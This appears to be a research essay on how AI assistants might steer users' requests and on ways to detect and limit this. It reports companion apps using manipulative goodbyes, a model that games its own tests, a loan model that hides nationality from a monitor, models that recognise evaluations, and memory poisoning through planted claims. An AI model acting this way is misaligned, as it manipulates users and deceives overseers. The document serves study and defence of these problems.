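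The researchers sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion before saying it was leaving. Two of the researchers checked each reply for emotional manipulation. They found it in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. The average across these five was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, promotes mental wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative.

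To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion built on GPT-4. The software then prompted them to say goodbye, and the companion gave one of six replies. Participants could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages per person | Further time |
|---|---|---|---|
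| An ordinary goodbye | – | 0.2 | 16 seconds |
| Hints that there is one more thing to say | 16% | 3.6 | 98 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm, in words | 13% | 1.6 | 63 seconds |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.5 | 55 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 seconds |
| Begs the user to stay | 21% | 0.9 | 42 seconds |

(The remaining tactic, ignoring the goodbye, made up 3%. The shares exceed 100% in total because some replies used several tactics.)

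The hint worked through curiosity, and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. People did not stay because they enjoyed the conversation. In 75% of 250 conversations that continued, the user said again that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment, the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, so it doesn't need a long relationship, but we can't infer much from this about people who have talked to a companion for a year.

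People who read the begging or arm-grabbing replies said they were more likely to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The hint had no such effect compared with an ordinary goodbye. A company that relied on complaints to find manipulation would therefore miss the hint, which kept people longest.

This experiment also shows an effect on what people asked next, unlike the other studies of beliefs and reliance. In the conversations the researchers examined, everyone who kept writing after the hint showed curiosity, often by asking what the companion wanted to say. After the other manipulative replies, 2% to 24% did. The hint prompted a question that most of these people would presumably not have asked after an ordinary goodbye. But the question was trivial, and participants had said goodbye only because the software told them to.

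We can't call the commercial apps' tactics steering without knowing where they came from. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether training, the developers' instructions or something else produced them. The companies earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they have a reason to keep people talking. But a chatbot playing a needy character could also have learned such lines from ordinary fiction.

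### How far do general assistants resemble companions?

De Freitas and colleagues chose companion apps because the apps' makers sell an emotional relationship, while a general assistant mainly does tasks. Someone who has received a corrected spreadsheet can leave without saying goodbye, and would find it odd if the assistant urged them to stay. We can therefore infer little about ChatGPT or Claude from the 37.4% figure. It doesn't apply to every companion app either, since Flourish is an exception.

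But people can turn a general assistant into a companion. Sharma and colleagues found that in Claude conversations with moderate or severe attachment, users most often treated the assistant as a substitute therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Some kept files describing the relationship so that they could restore it in a new conversation. Persistent memory now carries over some of that information automatically.

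The curiosity tactic also doesn't depend on affection. A companion that tells a departing user it has "one more thing" to say uses much the same device as the teaser endings that ChatGPT users complained about in March 2026. The experiment is therefore more relevant to general assistants than the audit is, although a hint about a haircut may be less tempting than one from a companion who seems to have a secret.

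### Learning, delegation and better goals

A defender of long use could say that these studies are all designed to detect harm and would miss most of the benefits. After six months, Owen may know more about tenancy law and ask sharper questions. He may have stopped checking routine emails because the assistant's drafts have been consistently good. He may have discovered that he wants to buy a flat one day and started asking for help with saving. His requests would have changed a great deal, and he would be right to be pleased with the changes.

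Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They don't count changed behaviour or deference as disempowering in itself, and give the example of people who use satellite navigation and can no longer navigate by the stars. They think losing a skill matters when the person needs it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. By that standard, Owen can safely forget how to format a spreadsheet, but it would be worse if he could no longer tell whether he wanted to move.

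The low rates in the Claude data also support the defender, especially since so much use was for software, where people usually want the work done. There is less evidence that long use makes people's lives better. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, and neither found discernible long-term benefits for wellbeing. Someone can learn a lot or save many hours without feeling any happier, so these trials don't settle the question. None of the studies described here measured whether people had learned anything or formed goals they later valued.

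Even if most of the change in a person's requests is good, a reward based on use doesn't separate the good changes from the bad. Suppose the same formula in Owen's budget breaks ten times a year. An assistant that silently repairs it each time handles ten requests. One that explains the fault the first time might handle only two, because Owen fixes the rest himself. Silent repair is better if Owen has no interest in spreadsheets, and the explanation is better if he hoped to learn, but counting sessions or completed tasks rewards silent repair five times as much in either case.

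## How could a developer tell steering from useful suggestions?

To show steering, a developer has to find out whether people who see an assistant's suggestion ask for different things from people who don't, and whether the training reward produced the suggestion. A difference in requests isn't enough, because a reminder about the forgotten clause in Owen's lease would change his next request, and so would the button about flats.

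Even a clear change in requests can be hard to interpret. In *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026), participants searched the web for one week without suggestions and two weeks with them. Their average query grew from 3.5 to 4.1 terms, and their average session shrank from 6.8 to 5.2 queries. The paper interprets this as better searching, which is plausible, but people who give up early also make fewer queries. Participants accepted 36.4% of the suggestions, which the paper takes as a sign that they were judging for themselves. We can't tell whether they judged well without knowing which suggestions deserved acceptance. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) has a design that could show this, because it gave students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal, four sound and four deliberately flawed, and asked them which to adopt.

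To test for steering more convincingly, a developer can compare users who have the feature with users who don't, ask users later whether they endorse the requests they made, and check whether the feature shifts requests in the direction the training reward favors.

### Comparing users with and without the feature

A *holdout group* is a randomly chosen set of users who don't get a feature. Because the choice is random, a large difference between these users and the rest must come from the feature. The developer should count typed requests as well as clicked ones, and decide beforehand which kinds of request to compare. If the assistant was trained on task completion, requests for easy tasks are a natural kind to compare.

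As an invented example, suppose each group has 50,000 users and the developer records one next request from each. Easy tasks make up 20% of these requests in the holdout group and 23% in the group with suggestions. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50,000 + 0.23 × 0.77 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0026

or about 0.26 percentage points. The shift of 3 points is more than 11 times as large, so chance can't explain it. (Recording one request per user matters here. A person's requests tend to resemble each other, so counting ten from each as if they were independent would exaggerate the precision.)

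The group with suggestions therefore made 11,500 easy requests instead of 10,000. The increase of 1,500 is a net figure, so the suggestions may have moved 1,500 people towards easy tasks, or 4,000 towards them and 2,500 away. Comparing only people whose previous request was hard would reveal some of that hidden movement.

Switching suggestions off for existing users is a poor substitute for a holdout group. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) compared an AI that started conversations about a user's content feed with the same AI when it waited for a question. The experiment needed separate groups because people can't forget an observation about their feed once the AI has made it. Similarly, Owen might still type a question about flats a week after the button disappeared.

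### Asking people again later

*Delayed endorsement* is whether a user still approves of having made a request when asked some time later. The developer has to ask about the request, not the answer, because Owen could think the list of flats was excellent and still wish he had written to his landlord.

Nobody can say which of the 11,500 easy requests were the extra ones, but comparing the groups gives an estimate. Suppose that a month later, users in the holdout group endorse 8,000 of their 10,000 easy requests, or 80%. Suppose also that the suggestions added 1,500 easy requests and did not change the other 10,000.

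| Endorsement of easy requests in the group with suggestions | Requests endorsed | Implied endorsement of the extra 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9,200 | 80% |
| 77% | 8,855 | 57% |
| 74% | 8,510 | 34% |
| 70% | 8,050 | 3% |

At 80%, the extra requests are as welcome as any others, and the suggestions seem to have helped people discover something useful. At 74%, users endorse only about a third of the requests that the suggestions added. A developer who looked only at the 74% figure might still be satisfied, because most users approve of what they asked for.

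These estimates need a lot of replies. The standard error on the 34% would be about 6 points if everyone answered and about 14 if one user in ten did. With so few replies, people who had stopped using the assistant would probably be missing. The developer also needs to know what the extra requests replaced. An endorsement rate of 57% could be an improvement if people would have regretted most of the requests they would otherwise have made, so the developer should ask both groups about their next request of any kind.

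A study of emotional support suggests that people can become more willing to choose an option without finding it better. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or another participant, then randomly assigned them one or the other for a five-minute chat. In the two experiments with chats (944 participants in the final analysis), people rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had preferred to talk to an AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose one in future, whether or not they had wanted one at first.

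The human partner was a stranger, so this doesn't show that people would choose an AI over a friend. Shi and colleagues also analysed 28 days of conversations, apparently from the trial by Fang and colleagues described earlier. Daily chats shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. The chats influenced whom people wanted to ask, but this isn't evidence of steering, because the study didn't test whether training had rewarded the shift.

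### Checking whether the shift follows the reward

To test for steering directly, a developer could train two versions of an assistant from the same starting point, one with cross-session credit and one without, and give each to a random group of users. Suppose easy tasks make up 23% of next requests with the first version, 20.5% with the second and 20% in the holdout group. Cross-session credit would then account for 2.5 points of the 3-point rise over the holdout group. If the figure were 23% for both versions, the rise would have some other cause, perhaps the text the model originally learned from.

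The developer has to compare the model with a version trained without the reward that might be causing the steering. For a model trained on clicks, that means leaving out the click reward.

A developer could make the test stricter by training another version that is rewarded less for easy tasks. If its suggestions shift towards whatever is now rewarded most, while users' needs stay the same, the change would be hard to explain as helpfulness.

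If the shift follows the reward and users reject most of the extra requests, the developer has found harmful steering. If users endorse those requests, the assistant is still steering, but its reward happens to match their interests. If users reject the requests but the shift doesn't follow the reward, the suggestions are probably just bad.

The results of training runs also vary by chance, as they did for Krueger and colleagues, so a developer would need several runs of each version, even with many users. Smaller models would take less compute, but they may be too weak to learn the behaviour. The developer also can't compare only the runs with the best retention, because choosing them that way would again reward the assistant for what happens in later sessions.

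### Estimating shifts before release

All these comparisons expose real users to an assistant that may be steering them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose estimating the effect in advance from records of how people used earlier systems.

The method represents a person's preferences at step t as a list of numbers uₜ and the item they choose as another list xₜ. The product xₜ · uₜ measures how much the person engages with the item. Nobody can observe uₜ, so the method assumes that people are more likely to choose items that engage them more. A neural network estimates a person's current preferences from their past choices, and is trained until those estimates predict the next choice well. The developer can then simulate a new recommender by repeatedly letting it offer items, sampling a choice and adding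 that choice to the history.

To judge the result, the researchers compare the preferences a recommender produces with preferences they regard as safe:

D = Σₜ E[xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

The distance D is large when people enjoy what they choose only because the recommender has changed their preferences. One version of uˢᵃᶠᵉ is the person's starting preferences. Another is the preferences the person would have developed with random recommendations, which the paper calls "natural preference shifts".

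In simulation, one recommender was trained for immediate engagement and another for long-term engagement. The table gives the total engagement with the chosen items under three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used to judge the choices | Immediate engagement | Long-term engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person had at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Those the person started with | 1.99 | −0.08 |
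| Those random recommendations would have produced | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The long-term recommender does better on the usual measure, but its distance from users' starting preferences is 7.57, about twice the 3.72 for the recommender trained for immediate engagement. It drove users towards one narrow set of preferences that made their choices more predictable. The recommender trained for immediate engagement pushed users the same way, though less strongly, so even a model that isn't rewarded for later sessions can shift users' preferences.

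The figures above use the simulated users' true preferences. When the researchers used preferences estimated from choices, the long-term recommender scored 1.28 by starting preferences and 2.05 by natural ones, so the method missed much of the damage. It still gave higher scores to recommenders trained with a penalty for such shifts than to those trained without one. Carroll and colleagues had deliberately built a setting where a recommender could gain by changing users' preferences, and real people's preferences are more complicated. The method also requires knowing which options a person chose from. A developer can know this for a list of suggested questions, but a person typing a request could have asked for almost anything.

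### Simulated users and memory audits

A developer can also avoid experimenting on people by simulating pairs of users who differ only in how easily they can be swayed. Williams and colleagues did nearly this with the background notes in their therapy setting. The developer could have both users send Owen's message about the rent and compare the assistant's suggestions. If the assistant pushes flats mainly on the more easily swayed user, it is responding to susceptibility more than to need. The match is never perfect, though, because a dependent person may need different help.

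Asking the model to explain itself is a weaker test. Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad and found some signs of strategic manipulation, but more often the reasoning justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded. A model that has learned to recommend flats may therefore give a sincere-looking argument for moving.

Memory needs its own audit, since a slanted note can affect many later suggestions. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes a system that decides whether new information should change an assistant's record of its user. Suppose the record says that an engineer likes detailed explanations, and the assistant then reads a request for short summaries without code. The engineer may have moved into management, may want brevity only for certain meetings, or may be sarcastic about a long answer. An attacker may also have hidden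 the request in a document.

Simple rules handle some of these cases badly. The paper proves that for any rule that looks only at where a statement came from and how long ago the assistant last confirmed the old preference,

false acceptances + false rejections ≥ 1 − δ

where both terms are rates, and δ measures how different planted statements look from genuine ones when the attacker imitates them as well as possible. If δ is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%.

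CAPTURE instead uses the whole history. It can keep the old preference, add a new one, limit a preference to one context, revise it, hold back a claim until there is more evidence, or ask the user. The researchers tested it on 480 simulated episodes.

| Method | Replies that follow genuine changes | Planted claims that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Favour recent information | 85.7% | 51.6% |
| Accept only what arrives through the user | 74.1% | 20.0% |
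| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% |

An attacker who could study CAPTURE's weights raised its failure rate to 24.7%, about the same as the 22.1% for the rule that trusts only the user. In another test, 40 people used a neutral assistant for two to three weeks, and the researchers replayed their histories with planted claims added. CAPTURE's lead over the best simple method in how often judges preferred its replies was 4.5 points, compared with 5.4 in the simulated episodes.

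The planted claims hardest to block were those a user had unknowingly pasted from a document. They succeeded 43.6% of the time against the rule of trusting the user, and 17.5% of the time against CAPTURE. An accepted suggestion enters the record the same way, as a message that the user sent but someone else wrote. But CAPTURE is designed to detect outside attackers. If a month of suggestions made Owen really want to move, CAPTURE would correctly record the change without checking what caused it.

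One part of CAPTURE would be useful for detecting steering. For each stored note n that the assistant cites, the system generates the reply again without the note and calculates

influence(n) = U(reply with n) − U(reply without n)

where U is a reward model's estimate of how useful the reply is to the user. Without this check, the system's score for citing the right evidence fell from 0.79 to 0.58. For steering, a developer would have to measure something else, because a note could replace the letter to Owen's landlord with a search for flats and leave U unchanged. It should compare which requests the assistant suggests with and without the note, and repeat this for notes written by models with and without cross-session credit.

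### Scoring how replies treat a user's aims

Tests of single replies are much cheaper. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) measured six behaviours that they think support people's control over their own lives, such as correcting misinformation and leaving important decisions to the user. They tested 25 models with 500 simulated requests for each behaviour. Another model, o3, scored each reply by starting at 10 points and deducting some for specified faults.

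"Avoid Value Manipulation" is the behaviour closest to steering. In these tests, the user cares about something unusual, such as palindromes, and has to weigh it against an ordinary benefit, such as money. A model loses points if it pushes the user towards the ordinary benefit. The average score was 42.1%. Meta's models scored 56.2% and Anthropic's 25.1%, although Anthropic's models did best overall across the six behaviours.

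A low score shows that a model tries to change its user's values, but it doesn't show that training rewarded the model for the requests that would follow. The model may just treat palindromes as a bad reason to turn down a job. A high score can also mislead, because the benchmark rewards clarifying questions when a request lacks important information. The version of Cursor's Composer that asked questions to avoid risky edits might have scored well.

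The automatic judge, o3, seems reasonably good by human standards. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it scored 0.58 against the average rating from a group of people, while individual people scored 0.32 against the average of the others. The lower score also shows how much people disagree about what supports a user's agency. Sturgeon and colleagues recommend that future work cover longer conversations and repeated sessions, and they warn developers not to train on the scores. The benchmark is more useful for spotting changes between model versions. For example, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on refusing to act as a partner or a professional such as a financial adviser, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

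### Where the tests can go wrong

Every version of an assistant affects what people ask for, so there is no neutral baseline. Users in a holdout group still read replies that affect what they ask next, and an empty text box favours people who already know what the assistant can do. Random suggestions also have an effect. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, they moved users in the opposite direction from the trained recommenders. The researchers used them as a rough substitute for a person who could consider all the available content, which nobody can do. A developer could compare against several baselines, such as no suggestions, random relevant ones and the previous version, and give more weight to a shift that appears against all of them. The comparison between training rewards depends less on the choice of baseline, because both groups see suggestions and only the training differs.

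The assistant may also have influenced the endorsement, as it would if seeing attractive neighbourhoods for a month had changed what Owen wants. Waiting longer wouldn't help if the suggestions continued. The developer could record people's aims at the start and compare them with the later answers, or describe Owen's situation to users in the holdout group and ask which request they would endorse. Neither method would show whether Owen was persuaded or learned something. If the people who changed their minds can cite facts that others accept once they hear them, learning is the better explanation.

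An average can hide a small group of badly affected users. Suppose 2% of users are easily swayed, as in one of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, and a developer compares 50,000 users who see suggestions with 50,000 who don't. If suggestions raise the susceptible users' share of easy requests from 20% to 30% and affect nobody else, the overall share rises by 0.2 percentage points, which is less than one standard error. Among the 1,000 susceptible users in each group, the difference would be about five standard errors, but the developer would have to know who they were. Testing 200 possible subgroups at the usual 5% threshold would produce about ten false alarms, so any group found this way needs a second test on new users.

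Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI's earlier *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautioned that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. Test recognition is a particular problem for simulated users and for requests about palindromes, which a capable model could easily identify as artificial. Holdout comparisons are less vulnerable because they use ordinary conversations with real people.

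### What companies have published

No company appears to have published a comparison of all its users' next requests with and without suggestions, a delayed-endorsement rate for the requests that suggestions produced, or a comparison of assistants trained with and without cross-session credit. The closest study done with a company's help is by Shi and colleagues, who used conversation data provided by OpenAI. It measured whether people preferred to talk to an AI or a human.

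Companies have published related measurements. ByteDance and Alibaba reported how often users clicked on different versions of their suggestions, and Cursor reported acceptance rates and dissatisfied follow-up messages. OpenAI has published tests of how well memory works and of whether its models recognise when they are being evaluated. Anthropic has used classifiers to look for disempowerment in Claude conversations.

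A company that already runs A/B tests on suggestions could add a group that sees none and classify the requests it logs. Measuring delayed endorsement would also require a survey. Outside researchers could run that survey, but they can't compare the effects of different training rewards on a commercial assistant unless the developer trains extra versions of it.

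## What could limit the incentive, and at what cost?

A developer that found steering with these tests could start by addressing its cause, the reward that a reply earns from later requests. Per-request credit removes that reward and is close to ordinary practice. Meta's developers, for instance, scored only the final reply when they trained their social chatbot. But per-request credit also removes the reward for useful preparation. If the assistant spends part of Monday collecting the rents of similar flats to improve Owen's chances in Tuesday's negotiation, it gets no reward for the extra work.

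Per-request credit also does nothing about habits that earn reward immediately. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a model that was trained on single replies and learned to pack several questions into one reply and to phrase questions as a choice between options. Both habits influence what the user writes next, although the model earned no reward from the user's answer. Training on whole simulated conversations, with the reward averaged over all the replies, produced the same habits. The researchers penalise such tricks, but this helps only with the ones they detect.

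Per-request credit doesn't help with click rewards either, because the click is itself the user's next request.

### Cutting one causal path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a more selective method. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, as a person's political beliefs might be. The agent still gets credit for later reward, but training calculates that reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have after a default action. In a causal influence diagram, this removes only the arrows from the agent's action to the delicate state.

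For an assistant, the delicate part would be the user's next request. If ā is a neutral closing and g(ā) is what Owen would have asked after it, the score of any other closing a is

E[U(a, g(ā))]

where U is the total reward. In the earlier example, a neutral closing still scores 0.58. Pushing flats and discouraging a change of mind both score 0.56, because each irritates Owen and neither gets credit for changing his request. But if collecting rents on Monday raises the chance of a successful negotiation from 50% to 60%, the neutral closing scores 0.66, so the assistant gets credit for its preparation.

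This objective also lets the assistant follow a user who changes his mind, which first-instruction scoring penalizes. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to clear the short path. An agent with the path-specific objective takes the long path, but if the person has ended up in the river by accident, it takes the short one.

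They also tested the method in the news simulation by Krueger and colleagues, where selecting between recommenders had made readers' interests change more. They calculated each recommender's selection score as if readers' interests had stayed the same, or had developed under random recommendations. Interests then drifted less, accuracy barely changed, and training took less than 15% longer. Some drift remained because simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests.

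The method is therefore safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that accidental effects are unlikely to do harm. In a counterexample from Farquhar and colleagues, the content people find most interesting also happens to radicalise them, so a recommender would radicalise people without any incentive to do so.

A developer also can't easily know what Owen would have asked after a neutral closing, because he reads only one closing. Without further assumptions, experiments can't measure such effects beyond a single step, so the developer would need a simulation or a rough estimate.

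Applying the same cut to clicks turns the click reward 1{gₜ₊₁ ∈ aₜ} into a reward for listing what the user would have asked for without suggestions. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, the flats button won on clicks. Now the letter button would be rewarded for 30% of people and the flats button for 5%, the shares who would have asked for each anyway. A developer could train such a model on messages typed by a holdout group. The drawback is that the model would become a pure predictor, with no reward for telling Owen about a lease clause he had forgotten.

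### Penalising changes in the user

A penalty on preference shifts keeps long-term training but lowers the reward for changing people. Carroll and colleagues tried such a penalty in the simulation they used to estimate these shifts. They gave equal weight to the three measures of engagement in the table.

| Preferences used to judge the choices | Long-term recommender | The same with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
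| Those the person had at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Those the person started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those random recommendations would have produced | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty largely prevented the harmful shift, but engagement on the usual measure fell by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree. Some of the lost engagement existed only because the recommender without the penalty had made its users easier to satisfy, though a company could not identify that part from its accounts. When the researchers trained both recommenders on a model of users learned from past behaviour, the loss was 14%.

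The penalty also applies to every unfamiliar change in preferences, even a harmless one. If Owen learned some tenancy law from the assistant and began to ask sharper questions, his preferences would have changed, and the assistant could lose reward for teaching him. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless systems. There appears to be no published trial of shift penalties or path-specific objectives on a deployed assistant.

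### Rewarding foresight without outcomes

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. After each step, the agent receives

r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what actually happens, and training never passes later reward back to earlier steps. A reviewer who thinks that collecting rents will help Owen can therefore reward the assistant on Monday, and Tuesday's outcome doesn't count towards Monday's reply.

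The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards at each step. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if it passed those tests, so the model was in effect setting its own next task. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but so simple that bad code could pass them. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code, as measured by tests it had not seen. The setting was somewhat artificial because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

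The loan experiment is closer to the problem of slanted notes. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten version. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the rewrites. With MONA, the model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information. Ordinary training can therefore teach a model to write a harmless-looking summary that biases its own later decision, although the experiment involved no user requests.

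The third setting was a small grid in which an agent could block a camera to collect a reward twice. The fully short-sighted agent didn't cheat, and cheating became more likely as the researchers extended the horizon.

MONA stopped working when the overseer's estimate depended on outcomes. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each loan decision and used the result as approval, the hidden signals returned. A reviewer who judged Monday's reply knowing that Owen came back on Tuesday could restore the incentive in the same way.

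Because the overseer has to see why a step is useful, an agent trained this way won't learn good strategies that nobody understands. The agent still has an incentive to impress the overseer, and MONA can't prevent bad behaviour that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattery. If reviewers like offers of flats, the assistant will make more of them.

Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems and recommend monitoring them more closely instead, though they allow exceptions where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They wrote this in January 2025, before ChatGPT began to do research overnight and propose tasks. They did not test MONA on a deployed assistant.

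### Limits on suggestions

Developers could change the product without waiting for a new training method, for example by rewarding an agent for proposing nothing. In Cursor's simplified scheme, with a reward of 0.25 for silence, the agent would need a 50% chance of acceptance to make a suggestion, up from 25%. Owen would see fewer proposals. He would still get the rent reminder but lose the far more valuable lease check, which he accepts only 40% of the time. Rewarding silence reduces the agent's influence, but the rewards still favor proposals that are easy to accept.

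Limiting how often an assistant can make proposals also leaves the incentive unchanged. In August 2026, OpenAI allowed free users up to three active scheduled tasks, each running at most once a day, although users create those tasks themselves. A similar cap on unrequested proposals would protect people's attention and might make their approval more meaningful. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, warns that frequent requests to confirm trivial actions could teach people to confirm everything (OpenAI, 2025). But an agent trained on acceptance and limited to one proposal a day would always choose the one users were most likely to accept, such as a reminder.

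A developer could address the choice of task more directly by training a separate model to write suggestions and not rewarding it for later completions. Training would then give that model no reason to favour easy work. The model would still need a rule against impossible suggestions, like ByteDance's, but a yes-or-no rule treats the negotiation and the list of flats alike, whereas a completion reward favours the flats. However, users would more often accept a suggestion and then see the assistant fail. Separating the models would also help much less if the developer then released whichever pair kept the most users.

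### Limits on memory

A stored note could show where it came from. "Has decided to move" would then become "Tapped a suggested search for flats on Tuesday", and the assistant would be less likely to mistake its own suggestion for Owen's decision. The note could also expire after a few months unless Owen confirmed it. Expiry works for plans and moods, but forgetting an allergy could be dangerous, so the time limit would have to depend on the type of note.

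Expiry also requires reliable deletion. In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Bogen describes tests by her team at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group. Some assistants claimed to have removed a memory but had only stopped mentioning it. A reader commented that they couldn't reproduce this in ChatGPT.

Asking users to approve each note before it is stored would be a fairly light burden, at least for the older kind of memory. The 80 ChatGPT users whose data Dash and colleagues studied had about 26 entries each. A background process that constantly revises its notes would need a different arrangement, perhaps a weekly list of changes. But approval mainly protects users against notes they recognise as wrong, and Owen would probably approve "Looking for a cheaper flat" because he did tap the button.

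### Approving actions is not choosing them

The approval rules in products such as dots and Muse let users veto sensitive actions. Suppose five tasks would help Owen this week and he would approve any of them. The agent almost always completes four of them but completes the fifth, a lease check, only half the time, so it proposes only the first four. Owen approves them all and nothing happens without his consent, but the veto gives him no say over the lease check because the agent never proposed it.

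OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec has a similar gap. It requires a clear *scope of autonomy* that sets out what the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. The assistant may not exceed this scope even when that seems to be in the user's interest. If a wider scope would produce much better results, the assistant should tell the user and ask for approval. This rule is sensible for actions, but a request for a wider scope is itself a proposal, and the user's answer depends partly on how the assistant words it.

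An agent could list the tasks it considered but didn't propose, or let Owen tell it which parts of his life to look at. Either would take some of the attention he hoped the agent would save him.

### Choosing versions and disclosing signals

A developer could refuse to choose between models by retention, but it would lose useful information, because people also leave assistants that are bad. As a compromise, it could compare retention on the same mix of requests. In the earlier example, version B kept more users than version A only because more of them asked for easy tasks. Both versions kept 60% of people who asked for the negotiation and 76% of those who asked for flats. With the mix of requests that follows a neutral closing (80% negotiation, 20% flats), both would keep 63.2% of users. The developer would then choose version A for its slightly better ratings.

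The correction assumes that people who ask for flats under one version are similar to those who ask for them under the other. It would also deny credit to a version that helped people discover better things to ask for.

Outsiders could see whether such an incentive could exist if a company disclosed whether clicks on suggestions, accepted proposals and return visits affect training, the choice between versions or the choice of system prompt. Competitors might learn something from the disclosure, and some people might try to manipulate these signals, but the company could name them without revealing how much weight each one has.

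### What OpenAI and Anthropic have promised

OpenAI's most direct statement about engagement, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), says the company cares more about whether people leave "having done what you came for" than about clicks or time spent, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. This aim is similar to that of first-instruction scoring. But OpenAI also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it expects those who benefit to subscribe for the long term. It doesn't say whether return visits affect training or the choice of models, which determines whether they create an incentive to steer.

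The Model Spec of October 2025 forbids models from pursuing revenue or sales for OpenAI as a goal. In one example, a user with little money asks about upgrading, and the model should point out that the free plan may be enough. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes this section as a commitment to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This commitment covers OpenAI's aims in training as well as the model's goals, but OpenAI still decides which time is beneficial.

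The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, including human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also adds guidance on how memories should inform a model's view of what a person wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. Owen's button would be a difficult case, since a search for flats could support his agency or divert him.

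These rules have two limits. A model can follow a ban on pursuing revenue and still tend to suggest easy tasks, because it can steer users without having a goal. OpenAI says the Spec describes the model, not the whole product, which includes features such as memory. The Spec therefore might not cover a separate system that chooses which buttons to show.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) presents commercial success as a means to the company's mission, and Anthropic does not want Claude to value that success for its own sake. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted person who cares about us is, and not to encourage reliance that isn't in someone's real interest. It considers reliance acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection, a standard close to delayed endorsement. Anthropic says the constitution directly shapes Claude's training but that Claude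 may not always live up to it.

Anthropic explains better what an assistant should avoid, while OpenAI discloses more about what it measures. In these documents, neither company promises not to use user retention to choose models.

### Advertising and subscriptions

These promises have to withstand commercial pressure, because advertising makes some requests worth more than others. Removal firms and letting agents would pay to reach someone searching for flats, but hardly anyone would pay to appear beside a letter to a landlord. A company that funds its assistant through advertising would therefore have a reason to make it suggest the flat search over the letter, even if both requests took equally long.

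A fixed-price subscription gives the company less reason to prolong conversations, because each extra session adds to its computing costs but brings in no extra money. But the company still benefits from anything that makes people renew. If Owen settles his rent and cancels, the company loses a customer even though he got what he came for. Bogen argues that personalisation appeals to companies even without advertising, because language models are fairly interchangeable and people are less likely to switch to a competitor when their assistant already knows a lot about them.

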